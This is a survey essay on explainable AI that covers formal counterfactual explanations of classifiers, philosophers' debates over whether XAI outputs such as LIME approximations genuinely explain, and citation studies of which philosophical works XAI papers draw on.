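*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* addresses another difference between Lewis's account and XAI methods. When there are closest worlds, Lewis requires the result to hold in all of them, whereas XAI methods usually return a single altered input. The second bank, for example, approves anyone with a job and either savings or a guarantor, so it refuses an applicant who has only a job. Adding either savings or a guarantor would lead to approval, but a method that returns one altered input might mention only savings. The paper defines a closest-world explanation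 that combines all the nearest approvals, which here gives "if you had had savings or a guarantor".

This explanation measures distance by the number of features that change. That works for yes-or-no features, but for amounts of money it is much cruder than Lewis's similarity. At the first bank, an income of ten million would be just as close as an income of 100,000, because each changes one feature. The explanation would also have to list an enormous number of closest worlds.

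Even when the list is finite, it can be very long. The paper reports tests on 3,755 predictions by tree ensembles, models that combine many decision trees. In 428 cases, the search for all the closest worlds did not finish within five minutes. In the rest, the median number of closest worlds was 19 and the largest was 17,697.

The paper therefore proposes a "conjunctive" counterfactual explanation, which specifies what to change and what to keep so that the new output is guaranteed whatever happens to the other features. The applicant with only a job could get this one: acquire savings, keep the job, and the guarantor makes no difference. A program finds it in two steps:

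1. Find a contrastive explanation (CXp) for the refusal, here {savings}, together with an altered application that the bank approves.
2. Find an abductive explanation (AXp) for that approval which includes the changed feature, here {job, savings}. The job is in the AXp but did not change, so the applicant has to keep it.

This partly addresses Barocas and colleagues' worry about applicants who don't know what they must keep unchanged. It takes about two seconds on average for the tree ensembles and less for small neural networks, which is much faster than listing all the closest worlds.

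The new explanations changed about two features on average. An implementation of Wachter and colleagues' method changed about 20, and found a valid counterfactual for 92% of the tree-ensemble predictions and 89% of the neural-network predictions. The comparison is not quite fair, because Wachter and colleagues' method minimizes the total size of the changes rather than their number. DiCE, a newer method that also returns single points, changed slightly more than two features on average.

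The guarantee makes explanations longer. For the neural networks, an explanation listed about 21 features to keep on average, which is a lot for an applicant to remember. In 22% of cases, the explanation fixed every feature and so covered only one altered input, although choosing that input more carefully reduced that share to 12%.

The guarantee also covers only the model's inputs, not the actions needed to change them. An applicant who has to leave their job to cash in a pension would gain the savings but lose the job, and would be refused again.

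## Philosophers of science on whether XAI outputs explain, 2019 to 2026

A counterfactual explanation can be exactly true of a model, but the formula LIME fits around a case is usually approximate. Philosophers of science disagree about whether either kind of output explains a decision and whether an output has to be true to be useful.

### Models of a model

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) argue in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that most XAI methods produce something closer to a scientific model than to an everyday explanation. They compare these outputs to Newtonian physics, which is good enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. GPS satellites, for instance, must allow for general relativity to be accurate enough. An expert who knows where an approximation fails can make good predictions with it, but it can mislead a layperson who takes it as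 an account of how the system works.

Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow a way of sorting a model's properties from the philosopher Mary Hesse. Some properties are known to match the thing modelled (positive analogies), some are known not to match (negative analogies), and some might or might not match (neutral analogies). To trust an approximation, people need to know which group each of its properties belongs to. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticize XAI researchers for generally avoiding the work of establishing this.

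The approximations also depend on choices that the recipient never sees. To measure what a salary contributed to a loan decision, a method has to compare it with some other salary, and it is unclear which one. With images, comparing each region with plain grey makes grey pixels seem to have no effect, and comparing the image with a blurred copy makes the classifier seem to ignore colour.

Mittelstadt and colleagues call approximations a "do it yourself kit" for explanations, because an expert can use one to answer many what-if questions. For non-experts, they recommend contrastive explanations, including the counterfactual method they proposed in 2017. A counterfactual gives one exact result, so it has no approximation error. They admit that the result may be irrelevant to what the person wants to know.

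### Understanding without a true explanation

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) accepts the comparison with scientific models but draws the opposite conclusion. Páez thinks nobody can meet Hempel's truth requirement, R4, for the decisions of an opaque model, and that XAI should therefore aim at understanding, which is possible even with some falsehood. A subway map gets the distances wrong, for example, but passengers understand the network better because of it.

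Other philosophers reply that understanding why something happened does require truth. Duncan Pritchard gives the example of someone who believes that vandals burned down their house, when faulty wiring caused the fire. This person does not understand why the house burned down. Páez answers with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge. The theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to say that the engineer cannot understand the collapse.

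Both examples seem right and are compatible. The homeowner is wrong about the cause, while the engineer relies on a theory whose errors are too small to affect the answer. An XAI output can be false in either way. If it attributes a refusal to low savings when the decision depended on the applicant's postcode, it is wrong about the cause, like the story about vandals, and calling the aim "understanding" does not correct the error.

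Páez's claim that true explanations are out of reach also looks too strong, since counterfactual explanations and AXps are true statements about opaque models. Páez does not count counterfactuals as explanations, because they describe what would have led to another outcome, while an answer to "why P rather than Q?" has to state a fact. But it is a fact about the bank's model that another 5,000 dollars in savings would have changed its output. On Woodward's account, explanations consist of such facts, and Páez uses Woodward's what-if questions as a test of understanding.

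The proposal has a practical advantage because researchers can measure understanding. Páez describes a study by Johan Huysmans and colleagues in which 51 business students solved credit-scoring problems using different kinds of model. The students were faster, more accurate and more confident with decision tables than with decision trees or lists of rules. Páez considers the evidence limited because the models were extremely simple and the participants were similar to one another.

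In a later chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez suggests replacing the name "explainable AI" with "understandable AI". Páez also expands on what understanding is, drawing on Henk de Regt and on Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski. On this view, people understand a system if they can use what they know about it, for instance to say correctly what it would have done with other inputs, to repair it, or even to game it. De Regt adds that standards of intelligibility change. In the seventeenth century, physicists found only contact forces intelligible, but after Newton's success they came to accept action at a distance.

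Juan Durán keeps the traditional idea of explanation and concludes that XAI does not yet provide explanations of that kind. In *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)* (2021), he argues that a genuine scientific explanation must have an explanans, an explanandum and an explanatory relation between them, and that people have long mistaken classifications for explanations. Mattioli and colleagues read him as denying that current XAI models genuinely explain.

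Suppose researchers fit a small decision tree that sorts loan applicants just as the bank's model does. The tree classifies the same people again, but it doesn't explain a refusal unless something connects its branches to what the model did. Durán's objection works well against such substitutes but is weaker against AXps and counterfactuals, which have the explanatory relations that Hempel and Woodward asked for.

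### Hempel applied to a breast scan

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), by contrast, claim in *What is Interpretability?* that neural networks are already explainable, and that XAI researchers have needlessly devised new notions of explanation. Their example is a network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density, a risk factor for cancer. Its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms, and it matched expert assessments 77% of the time in testing and 90% in a clinic.

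They apply four philosophical accounts to this network:

- A D-N explanation lists every weight in the network, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category. The classification follows from these.
- An inductive-statistical explanation uses details of the training to show why the network's outputs are probably accurate.
- A causal explanation of Salmon's kind follows the signals from layer to layer.
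- A mechanistic explanation describes the network's parts, what each does and how they are organized.

Erasmus and colleagues mainly argue that making an explanation more complex does not make it any less of an explanation, which they call the indefeasibility thesis. If a conclusion follows from one law, it also follows from ten laws that together entail that law. The longer argument is harder to understand, but it is still a deduction. Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. On this view, LIME interprets an explanation that already exists.

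*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) illustrates how little such an explanation may help. A bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a network called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her a diagram of the network's ten layers and roughly 150,000 connections, and lets her watch her data pass through them until "550" comes out. She now has everything the D-N explanation requires, but she still can't tell whether the problem was her income, late credit card payments or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. Erasmus and colleagues would say that Lucie has an explanation she does not understand. Cappelen and Dever use her case to ask what makes "550" mean anything about her credit, and they look for the answer in theories of meaning.

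In his later chapter, Páez criticizes each of the four applications. His best objection to the D-N version is that Hempel did not allow a law to be merely a finite list of particular facts, and a list of weights seems to be one. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) also doubt that a network is a law, and add that this use of Hempel is unconnected to what XAI researchers do.

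Erasmus and colleagues could treat the weights as particular conditions in the explanans rather than as laws, like the glass tube in Hempel and Oppenheim's thermometer example. The laws would then be those that govern the computer. This would make the explanation even longer, but according to Erasmus and colleagues' own thesis, the length does not matter.

Páez also claims that nobody can verify the weights, because many different settings would fit the training data equally well. This is true before training, but afterwards a file stores one setting. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count exact knowledge of the weights among the advantages of studying networks. Páez's objection holds only for outsiders like Lucie, who have to trust that the bank has shown them the right file.

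A third objection is that talk of causes inside a network is only an analogy, because the network is a mathematical object and sends no physical signals. But the bank's decision came from a computer, and changing a value stored there changes the decision, which is all that Woodward's account requires of a cause. Páez thinks Woodward's account would have suited Erasmus and colleagues better than Salmon's, but they avoided it because they thought it requires explanations to be "deeper or more satisfying".

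The statistical version is the weakest. Páez points out that it explains why the network is usually right, but a patient wants to know why the network put her scan in the "dense" category.

Even if Erasmus and colleagues can answer these objections, their standard for "explainable" is low. They accept that a D-N explanation is still an explanation, though a much worse one, when the hexing of the salt is added to it. They also agree with Páez that people usually want understanding from XAI. Their remaining disagreement is largely about which activity to call "explanation", and settling it would not help the bank decide what to say to Lucie.

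### A straight line near one applicant

*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher 2022) addresses what Fleisher calls the rationalization objection. Methods such as LIME explain a model by building a second one, which works quite differently from the original and sometimes disagrees with it. Critics conclude that the explanations are rationalizations, like the reasons people invent for what they have already done. Cynthia Rudin made a similar point in 2019, in a passage that Páez quotes: "Explanations must be wrong." She reasoned that if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the original.

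Rudin's argument applies to methods meant to copy a model, but not to explanations such as AXps, which leave things out without saying anything false. Fleisher defends the copies on the grounds that scientists use idealizations all the time. Idealizations are features of a scientific model that misrepresent its target, and he reports a consensus that people can learn a great deal from models that contain them. His conference abstract *Idealization and Explainable AI* applies this defence to LIME, whose simple formulas omit unimportant features and highlight the causal patterns that matter.

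Some philosophers reply that the false parts of an idealized model make it convenient, and that only its true parts add to anyone's understanding. An example helps to show which parts of a LIME-style approximation are true. Suppose that a lender's score depends on the number of years t that an applicant has spent in their current job. With everything else about the applicant fixed,

score = 40 + 20t − 2t²

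and the lender approves a score of 96 or more. An applicant with two years in the job scores 72. The straight line that fits the curve best at that point is

72 + 12 × (t − 2)

| Years in the job | Actual score | Score according to the line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72 | 72 |
| 2.5 | 77.5 | 78 |
| 4 | 88 | 96 |
| 5 | 90 | 108 |
| 8 | 72 | 144 |

If the applicant asks whether their short time in the job lowered their score, the line shows that it did and that each extra month would have added about one point. Every year counts equally on the line, which is false, but the error hardly matters for small changes. The line is "true enough" for this purpose, a phrase Páez adopts from the philosopher Catherine Elgin.

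The line wrongly predicts that the applicant will be approved if they wait two more years before applying again. Their actual score will then be 88, and it never rises above 90, so no wait will be long enough. By Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's standard, an applicant who relies on this prediction does not understand the model, because they draw a false conclusion about what it would do.

Fleisher's defence therefore succeeds for one question and fails for the other, and nothing in the line shows which question it can answer. Physicists know roughly where Newtonian physics stops working, but the applicant has only the number 12. The lender could fix this by stating the range over which the line is accurate. The line is too high by 2(t − 2)² points, so it is accurate to within half a point for anyone within six months of two years. Mittelstadt and colleagues and Páez both insist that users must know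 such limits, so critics and defenders of approximations agree on this point.

The choice of range can also change the result. The curve rises until year five and then falls symmetrically, so a fitted line that weights everyone with zero to ten years in the job equally is flat, which suggests that time in the job makes no difference. LIME gives closer cases more weight, and could produce any slope between 0 and 12 depending on how quickly the weights fall off.

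A lender could exploit this to hide a feature it would rather not discuss. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) notes the criticism that XAI methods disagree, are necessarily false and are open to manipulation. Sullivan wants to separate idealizations from deceptive explanations without demanding strict truth, which scientists have not demanded of their own models either. In the example, the difference seems to depend on whether the lender discloses the range and can justify it by the applicant's question.

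Even a strictly true explanation would not fully protect the applicant. In *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, McDonnell imagines a biased system that rejects someone because their employment contract is too short, but would have rejected them for their ethnicity if the contract had been longer. The short contract is the real reason, but stating it alone hides the bias and wrongly suggests that a longer contract would help. McDonnell recommends asking, "Why did the system reject this person rather than accept them?" A correct answer must mention both the short contract and the bias, since removing only one would not have led to acceptance.

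### Explanations inside the network

Other philosophers want researchers to look inside the network instead of approximating it from outside. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that safety requires knowing how trained systems work as a whole, and that researchers should seek that knowledge using the discovery strategies of the life sciences. Their explanations would be modeled on the kind that Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described in 2000. Biologists, for example, explain how cells make proteins by identifying parts, such as ribosomes and messenger RNA, and what those parts do, such as binding to each other.

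Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by four conditions its explanations must meet. The explanations must be about the model itself ("model-level"), refer to things that really exist in it ("ontic"), trace step by step how causes lead to the output ("causal-mechanistic"), and be open to refutation ("falsifiable"). LIME's linear approximation of a model fails the third condition, even where it is accurate.

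The second condition raises an old dispute. Craver has used "explanation" to mean the mechanism in the world, so explanations cannot be right or wrong: "They just are." Although this usage would support their conclusion, Erasmus and colleagues reject it because it makes every network explainable simply by existing, and people who call for explainable AI are asking for more. In a later chapter, Páez dismisses the same idea as trivial.

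Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which consists of the computations it performs on what it has learned to represent. But they also require researchers to extract this explanation, and the researchers' version can be false, so the view seems to avoid the charge of triviality. Craver's mechanism "just is", but researchers can describe it wrongly, and interchange interventions are one way to check their description.

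They also connect understanding with compression. An equation and the starting position and speed are enough to reproduce the motion of an ideal pendulum, without a record of where it was at every moment. But a good explanation has to be short in a way that people can follow, since zipping a file makes it shorter without making it easier to understand.

Whether networks have such explanations is an open question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalize, and they think mechanistic interpretability would be hopeless if this were false. They cite cases where researchers have found genuine algorithms, but accept that networks may also memorize answers or rely on a collection of unreliable shortcuts. A network that does so would have a mechanism but perhaps no explanation short enough to be useful. Williams and others called in 2025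 for philosophers to help with this research, and philosophers might help by working out what a satisfactory explanation of such a network would look like.

### When methods agree

Researchers usually have no independent record of a network's real reasons against which to check an explanation. Schuster and Boge propose robustness as a substitute, citing the biologist Richard Levins's remark that truth is "the intersection of independent lies". They set two requirements:

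- Explanation method robustness: a single method gives consistent explanations of relevantly similar cases.
- Explanatory robustness: different methods give the same explanation in comparable contexts.

The first check has to come before comparing methods, because several unreliable methods might agree by accident or share a mistake. It is useful because the lender can do it without knowing the formula for the curve. If a small change in the range moves the slope of the lender's straight line from 12 towards 0, the method is not robust for this applicant.

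Agreement between methods is harder to interpret. LIME and SHAP both describe an output as a sum of separate contributions, so where features work only in combination, both may mislead in the same way, and their errors are not independent. Disagreement is not always a bad sign, since SHAP and a counterfactual explain different things about a refused loan. Schuster and Boge's restriction to comparable contexts can allow for this, but only if someone has first worked out what each method explains. They accept several kinds of explanation and think the choice between them should depend on the purpose.

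### Which philosophers they use

The works in this debate draw on a wider range of philosophers than most XAI methods do.

| Work | Philosophers it relies on |
|---|---|
| Mittelstadt and colleagues | Hesse, Lewis, Lipton |
| Páez, in both works | Elgin, de Regt, Woodward, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski |
| Erasmus and colleagues | Hempel, Salmon, Craver, de Regt |
| Fleisher | Elgin, Angela Potochnik, Michael Strevens |
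| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Hempel, de Regt, Strevens |
| Schuster and Boge | Salmon, Philip Kitcher, van Fraassen |
| McDonnell | Lewis, van Fraassen, Woodward |

Computer scientists also cite Hempel, Lewis and Lipton, and add Pearl and Halpern for their mathematics. Craver's work on mechanisms matters mainly to people who study the insides of networks. The XAI methods described earlier did not draw on De Regt or Elgin, probably in part because Miller's survey, through which much of this philosophy reached XAI, concentrated on everyday explanations of single events. De Regt and Elgin write about how scientists understand things through theories and models, which is more relevant to a method whose output is itself a model.

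Woodward's work connects philosophers and practitioners best because his what-if questions suit philosophers, and practitioners can answer them by rerunning a model with different inputs. The philosopher McDonnell even ends by directing practitioners to Pearl.

The XAI work on contrasts uses Lipton's 1990 essay on "why P rather than Q?", but Páez uses a later essay, in which Lipton argues that people can understand something without having an explanation of it. For example, someone who watches a mechanical model of the solar system may see why planets sometimes appear to move backwards without being able to put it into words.

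## Which philosophical works XAI papers cite, and how concentrated the citing is

Computer scientists write most XAI papers, and they cite different works than the philosophers who debate XAI do. A few researchers have counted these citations, which shows which works XAI papers mention but not how they use them. A work gets one citation from a paper whether the paper builds a method on the philosopher's definition or names the philosopher in a footnote.

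### A reading list from 2017

Miller and colleagues made an early count for their 2017 paper criticizing XAI, using a list of related work from the website of an XAI workshop whose organizers had asked people to send in papers. On 16 May 2017 the list had 23 articles. They left out one, a psychologist's survey of research on explanation, and scored the other 22, of which they judged 17 to be about XAI.

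To score 1, an article had to cite at least one work that was mainly about how people explain things and that supported its claims with data from experiments on people. The cited work also had to come from outside computer science or add to the general understanding of explanation. An article scored 2 if it also described an explanation algorithm based on such research.

| Score | Articles about XAI | Other articles |
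|---|---|---|
| 0: cites no such work | 11 | 4 |
| 1: cites such work | 4 | 0 |
| 2: also builds an algorithm on it | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear | 1 | 0 |

These figures give five XAI articles that cite research on human explanation, although the text of the paper says four.

Miller and colleagues introduced the scan as a check on whether XAI builds on philosophy as well as psychology, but their scoring rules measured only the use of behavioural research. An article that took its whole method from Lipton's essay on contrasts or Hempel and Oppenheim's paper would have scored 0, because neither work reports experiments. The sample was also very small, and Miller and colleagues called it "merely illustrative".

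### The ten most cited works

Jacovi made a much larger count using Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. A keyword search found 3,101 papers with at least two terms such as "interpretability" or "saliency" in the title or abstract. In a random sample of 100 of them, 99 belonged in the collection. Jacovi then added:

- 766 papers from reading lists that other people had compiled
- 648 papers, picked by hand from the 2,000 works that the papers found so far cited most
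- 709 papers, found by following references and citations and applying the two-term rule until nothing new turned up

Jacovi removed 25 mistaken entries, leaving 5,199 papers dated up to the end of December 2022. The method favours computer science papers, influential papers, and papers that use the standard terms.

XAI-CS is the set of XAI papers that Semantic Scholar classes as computer science. The table lists the ten works these papers cite most among those Semantic Scholar classes as philosophy. Jacovi gives only the titles and percentages, so the last column adds the likely authors.

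| Work | Share of XAI-CS citations to philosophy | Likely author and subject |
|---|---|---|
| *Contrastive Explanation* | 6.4% | Lipton, on "why P rather than Q?" |
| *Causality: Models, Reasoning and Inference* | 5.6% | Pearl, on structural causal models |
| *The Book of Why* | 3.5% | Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, on causation for general readers |
| *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* | 3.5% | Hempel and Oppenheim, on explanation by laws |
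| *Causality* | 3.1% | Probably Pearl's book again |
| *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* | 3.1% | Venkatasubramanian and Alfano |
| *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* | 2.0% | Salmon, on causal explanation |
| *Scientific Explanation* | 1.9% | Unclear |
| *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution* | 1.7% | Hilton and Slugoski, on abnormal conditions |
| *Combining explanation and argumentation in dialogue* | 1.2% | Floris Bex and Douglas Walton |

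The first entry is almost certainly Lipton's essay. Miller's 2021 paper has the same main title, but it also has a subtitle, and Jacovi's list keeps subtitles.

The percentages are shares of citations to philosophy, not of papers. Jacovi doesn't give the total number of these citations, but the rounded shares imply a minimum. Shares of 1.9% and 2.0% must come from different whole numbers of citations, which requires a total above 500, and fitting all ten shares requires at least 745. If the total is 750, Lipton's 6.4% would be 48 papers, less than 1% of the collection.

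Mattioli and colleagues wrote in 2024 that people had rarely connected the philosophical discussion of explanation with XAI. A total of 745 citations to philosophy would be about one for every seven papers in the collection, which fits their impression fairly well. But the true total could be higher, and many XAI papers may cite a philosopher without seriously connecting the two discussions.

The ten most cited entries account for 32% of citations, and less than half of that share goes to the philosophy of explanation. Lipton, Hempel and Oppenheim, Salmon, and the unclear entry *Scientific Explanation* together receive 13.8%. The three entries that are probably Pearl's receive 12.2%. The remaining 6% goes to a psychology paper, a paper on dialogue by argumentation researchers, and Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's paper, which itself contributes to the debate about explaining automated decisions.

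XAI papers that Semantic Scholar classifies as philosophy cite very different philosophical works from these. Such papers also have comparatively little influence outside XAI, since an unusually large share of the citations they receive comes from other XAI papers.

### Whether Lipton or Pearl comes first

Pearl's *Causality* came out in 2000, with a second edition in 2009, and many people cite it without its subtitle. Both "Causality" entries seem likely to be this book, which would give it 8.7% of the citations, more than Lipton's essay, but this can't be confirmed from the published data. Jacovi's dataset, *XAI-Scholar*, leaves out each paper's references and citations because they take up about a gigabyte. Identifying the two entries would mean downloading that data again from Semantic Scholar, whose records may have changed since 2022.

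The same problem affects *Scientific Explanation*, which could be an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a collection that Philip Kitcher and Salmon edited in 1989, or a 1953 book by R. B. Braithwaite. Citing the encyclopedia article would suggest that XAI researchers read summaries of the philosophy, whereas citing the 1989 collection would suggest that they read the specialists.

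Lipton's citations may be split too, because his essay also exists as a 1991 book chapter with a slightly different title, *Contrastive Explanations* (Lipton 1991). If Semantic Scholar classed a second record of the essay as philosophy, it would have at most 1.2% of the citations, since it isn't in the top ten. Lipton's total would then be at most about 7.6%, below Pearl's 8.7%. So Pearl's book probably leads if its two entries belong together.

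No work by Lewis is in the top ten, although Wachter and colleagues drew on his idea of closest worlds and Miller used his account of causal explanation. His absence does not show that XAI researchers ignore him, because the list ranks works rather than authors and his citations are divided among at least three works: *Counterfactuals*, "Causation" and "Causal Explanation". If each had just under 1.2%, together they would roughly match Hempel and Oppenheim's paper.

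Semantic Scholar may also have filed some of Lewis's works under another field or split them between records. Even a specialist online index of philosophy has two records of Lewis's *Counterfactuals*, each with more than a thousand citations, and one of them gives the page numbers of Lewis Creary and Christopher Hill's review of the book.

### Measuring the concentration

The top-ten share is the percentage of all citations from one field to another that go to the ten most cited works. It is easy to understand, but it takes no account of how citations are divided within the top ten or among all the other works. Another measure is the sum of the squared shares:

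S = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Each s is one work's share of the citations, written as a fraction. S is the chance that two citations drawn at random, with the first put back before the second draw, are to the same work. If n works had equal shares, S would be 1/n, so 1/S is the number of equally cited works that would give the same concentration.

For philosophy, the top ten contribute

0.064² + 0.056² + … + 0.012² ≈ 0.0128

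The other 68% of the citations add at most 0.68 × 0.012 ≈ 0.0082 to this, because no other work can have a share above 1.2%. Reaching that maximum would take about 57 more works with 1.2% each. S therefore lies between 0.013 and 0.021, as if the XAI-CS citations were spread equally over 48 to 78 works. If the two "Causality" entries are one book, the range falls to between 41 and 61 works.

The same calculation works for the other fields in Jacovi's tables.

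| Field that XAI-CS cites | Top-ten share | Sum of squared shares | Equivalent number of equally cited works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | About 80% | About 0.22 | About 5 |
| Philosophy | 32% | 0.013 to 0.021 | 48 to 78 |
| Psychology | 6.6% | Below 0.005 | More than 200 |
| Computer science | 6.5% | Below 0.005 | More than 200 |

The highest possible figure for philosophy is 78, well below the lowest possible figure for psychology or computer science. XAI-CS citations to philosophy are therefore much more concentrated than those to the other two fields, however the citations outside the top ten are distributed.

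Citing of legal works looks even more concentrated, mainly because "Accountable Algorithms" has 44.4% of the citations. But the percentages for law fit a total of only 54 citations, and small totals raise every measure of concentration. If XAI-CS had cited 54 legal works once each, the top ten would still have had 10/54, or 19%, of the citations, and S would have been 1/54, or 0.019, which is within the range for philosophy.

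Without "Accountable Algorithms", there are 30 citations to 20 legal works, none cited more than four times. The ten most cited works would still receive 67% of the citations, about twice the top-ten share in philosophy. This high share reflects the small number of citations more than how XAI researchers read law.

XAI-CS made 745 citations to philosophical works, which is enough to avoid most of this problem. If each citation had been to a different work, the top-ten share would have been 1.3% and S would have been 0.0013. The actual figures are at least ten times higher.

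Small totals also make it hard to test one of Jacovi's general conclusions, that papers outside a field cite a narrower range of its works than papers inside it. In psychology, the top-ten shares suggest the opposite. The ten most-cited psychology works receive 10.1% of the citations to psychology in XAI papers classed as psychology, compared with 6.6% in XAI-CS papers. But the 10.1% is consistent with a total of about 300 citations, of which the tenth work has only two, so this comparison can't show which group cites a wider range of works.

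### Which research areas cite each other

Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, studied research areas rather than single works. They started from Jacovi's collection and added papers that cite, or are cited by, more than one paper in it. The resulting network has 20,604 papers from 1889 to 2023 and 306,668 citations. They then used an algorithm to group papers with dense citation links into research areas.

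The study examined how much recent XAI research relies on the field's foundations. It counted an area as foundational if it was long-lived and coherent and linked many other areas between 2000 and 2010, and as recent if its papers were six years old or less on average. It measured the connection between two areas as the percentage of all possible citations between them that exist. If a fifth of the papers in one area each cite a tenth of the papers in the other, the figure is 2%.

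Cunningham and Greene conclude that recent research makes only limited use of the foundations, and that this use varies by topic. Computer vision areas, for example, rely more on recent central topics than on older ones. An area on discrimination and fairness cites the methodological foundations more than areas on hate speech and gender bias do.

The study lists statistics, cognitive science and interpretable machine learning as foundations, but not philosophy, so its main result doesn't measure how much recent XAI takes from Hempel or Lewis. The result does suggest that philosophy was not one of the main links between areas in the field's early years. The study is not an independent check on Jacovi's, because it started from the same papers and probably shares their bias towards computer science.

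Cunningham and Greene also looked for "knowledge gaps", which are pairs of areas that cite each other much less than expected. Their model calculates the expected citation rate from how similar the two areas' texts are and how similarly they cite other areas. Contrastive explanation had large gaps with research on chatbots and on image recognition. Counterfactual explanation and recourse had large gaps with object detection and with medical imaging of brain tumours.

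One area is labelled "explanations/idealization/scientific/mental models/understanding", which seems to describe the philosophical debate about whether approximations can explain. Research on brain tumour images has one of its five largest gaps with this area. That gap may matter, because a doctor who relies on an approximate explanation of a scan has good reason to care where the approximation fails. Other gaps may be harmless. For example, someone who trains a network to outline tumours can probably do without the literature on refused loans, even if a statistical model predicts more citations.

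### The conceptual literature keeps to itself

Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano (2026) provide a much newer count in *Multiplex coupling*. They took 3,628 journal articles from Scopus, published between 2017 and 2025, with "explainable AI", "explainable artificial intelligence" or "XAI" in the title, and could analyse 3,488 of them. They grouped the articles once by the works they cite and once by their keywords, and then compared the groups.

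The two groupings hardly matched. Two articles that cited the same works were only slightly more likely than a random pair to share keywords (a correlation of 0.04), because articles on very different subjects cite the same technical papers. For example, one group of 434 articles cites the same literature on visual explanations for image classifiers, but their subjects include brain tumours and plant diseases.

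The largest group contains 475 articles that share citations to surveys and conceptual papers on explainability, including work on "the social sciences of explanation". Aria and colleagues name each group after words in the titles of the works it cites most distinctively, and "social sciences" comes first in this group's name. The words probably come from the subtitle of Miller's survey, *Insights from the Social Sciences*.

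Unlike the technical groups, the conceptual literature does not spread reliably into applied subjects. When Aria and colleagues repeated their analysis with finer and coarser groupings, its only link that survived each time was to the topic of explainability itself. They conclude that a few technical literatures carry explanation methods into applied fields, while the conceptual literature "keeps its own topics". Papers about what an explanation is therefore seem to be cited mainly by other papers about explanation, and are less likely to be cited by, for example, an article that uses SHAP in landslide prediction.

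None of the 22 groups consists mainly of articles that share philosophical sources. The method can find such a group, because in a separate collection of 1,521 articles on disinformation it found 75 that shared a philosophical literature on what disinformation is. The two collections come from different databases, so the comparison is only suggestive. The search for XAI articles also required one of three phrases in the title, which would have missed most work under the name "interpretability". Aria and colleagues grouped articles rather than ranking philosophical works, so their study does not update Jacovi's top ten, which is now almost four years old.

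### Why so few works

The concentration could partly be an artefact of how databases record citations. Scopus, for instance, often lists one work in several forms. When Aria and colleagues matched these forms, the number of distinct references fell from 177,225 to 147,228, and the number of works cited at least twice rose from 8,694 to 16,270. The groups of articles before and after the matching had little in common.

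Such errors split a popular work's citations among several records, as may have happened with Pearl's *Causality*, and so make citing look less concentrated than it is. Correcting them would tend to raise the figures for philosophy.

Errors in how Semantic Scholar files works are a bigger concern. It classed Hilton and Slugoski's psychology paper as philosophy, and *Causal Inference in Statistics: A Primer*, a textbook Pearl co-wrote, as psychology. Its list for law includes the name of a journal, "The University of Chicago Law Review", as if it were a paper.

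We can check how much this matters by removing the six works in the philosophy top ten that are by Pearl or are not mainly about the philosophy of explanation. These six account for 18.2% of the citations. The other four account for 13.8%, which is 17% of the citations left after the removal. Replacing the six with the next most cited works would bring the top-ten share to at most 26%, because each of those works has no more than 1.2% of the original total. Even 17% is far above psychology's 6.6%, so filing errors in the list can change the ranking but do not explain the concentration. Missing works could explain it only if Semantic Scholar had filed a very large number of philosophical citations outside philosophy.

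Many XAI researchers may also find philosophy through Miller's survey. It is one of the ten computer science works that XAI-CS cites most, with 0.4% of those citations. Mueller and colleagues recommended it to readers interested in the philosophy. The first of the survey's four findings is that explanations are contrastive, and Lipton's essay on contrasts is at the top of the philosophy list. In his 2021 paper, Miller takes the term "fact" from Lipton but cites the survey for the claim that people ask contrastive questions.

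The publisher's abstract of Lipton's essay also gives some support for this idea. It defends a causal account of explanation against the D-N account and never mentions facts, foils or contrasts, so someone who cites the essay for those ideas must have read further or learned about them from another source. Between September 2016 and September 2017, the publisher's page for *Contrastive Explanation* had 427 views of the abstract and 53 of the full text. Not all of those readers were XAI researchers, and some people will have read the essay elsewhere.

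But Miller's survey can explain only part of this list. Hempel and Oppenheim's paper is joint third, although the survey gave it only a few lines and Miller and colleagues had advised XAI researchers not to build on it. They also noted in 2017 that XAI articles sometimes cited and used the paper's D-N account, so the practice predates the survey's influence. Miller also relied on Lewis, but no work by Lewis is on the list.

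The survey also discusses far more than ten works, so it would produce this concentration only if most readers took one or two ideas from it and cited the standard source for each. Someone could test this by downloading the references again and checking whether Lipton's share rose after 2017, and how many of the papers that cite Lipton also cite Miller.

Pearl's share probably has more to do with how easily programmers can use his work, as Janzing and colleagues and Karimi and colleagues did. His books are also standard references for causal inference, so some of the 12.2% may come from papers that cite him only as a source on causation, not for a theory of explanation.

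Lipton's essay offers a distinction rather than a formalism, so usable mathematics does not explain the rest of the list. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* defines explanation mathematically and appeared in a philosophy journal, but it is not in the top ten. It may have been too complicated for most XAI papers, or Semantic Scholar may have classified it as computer science.

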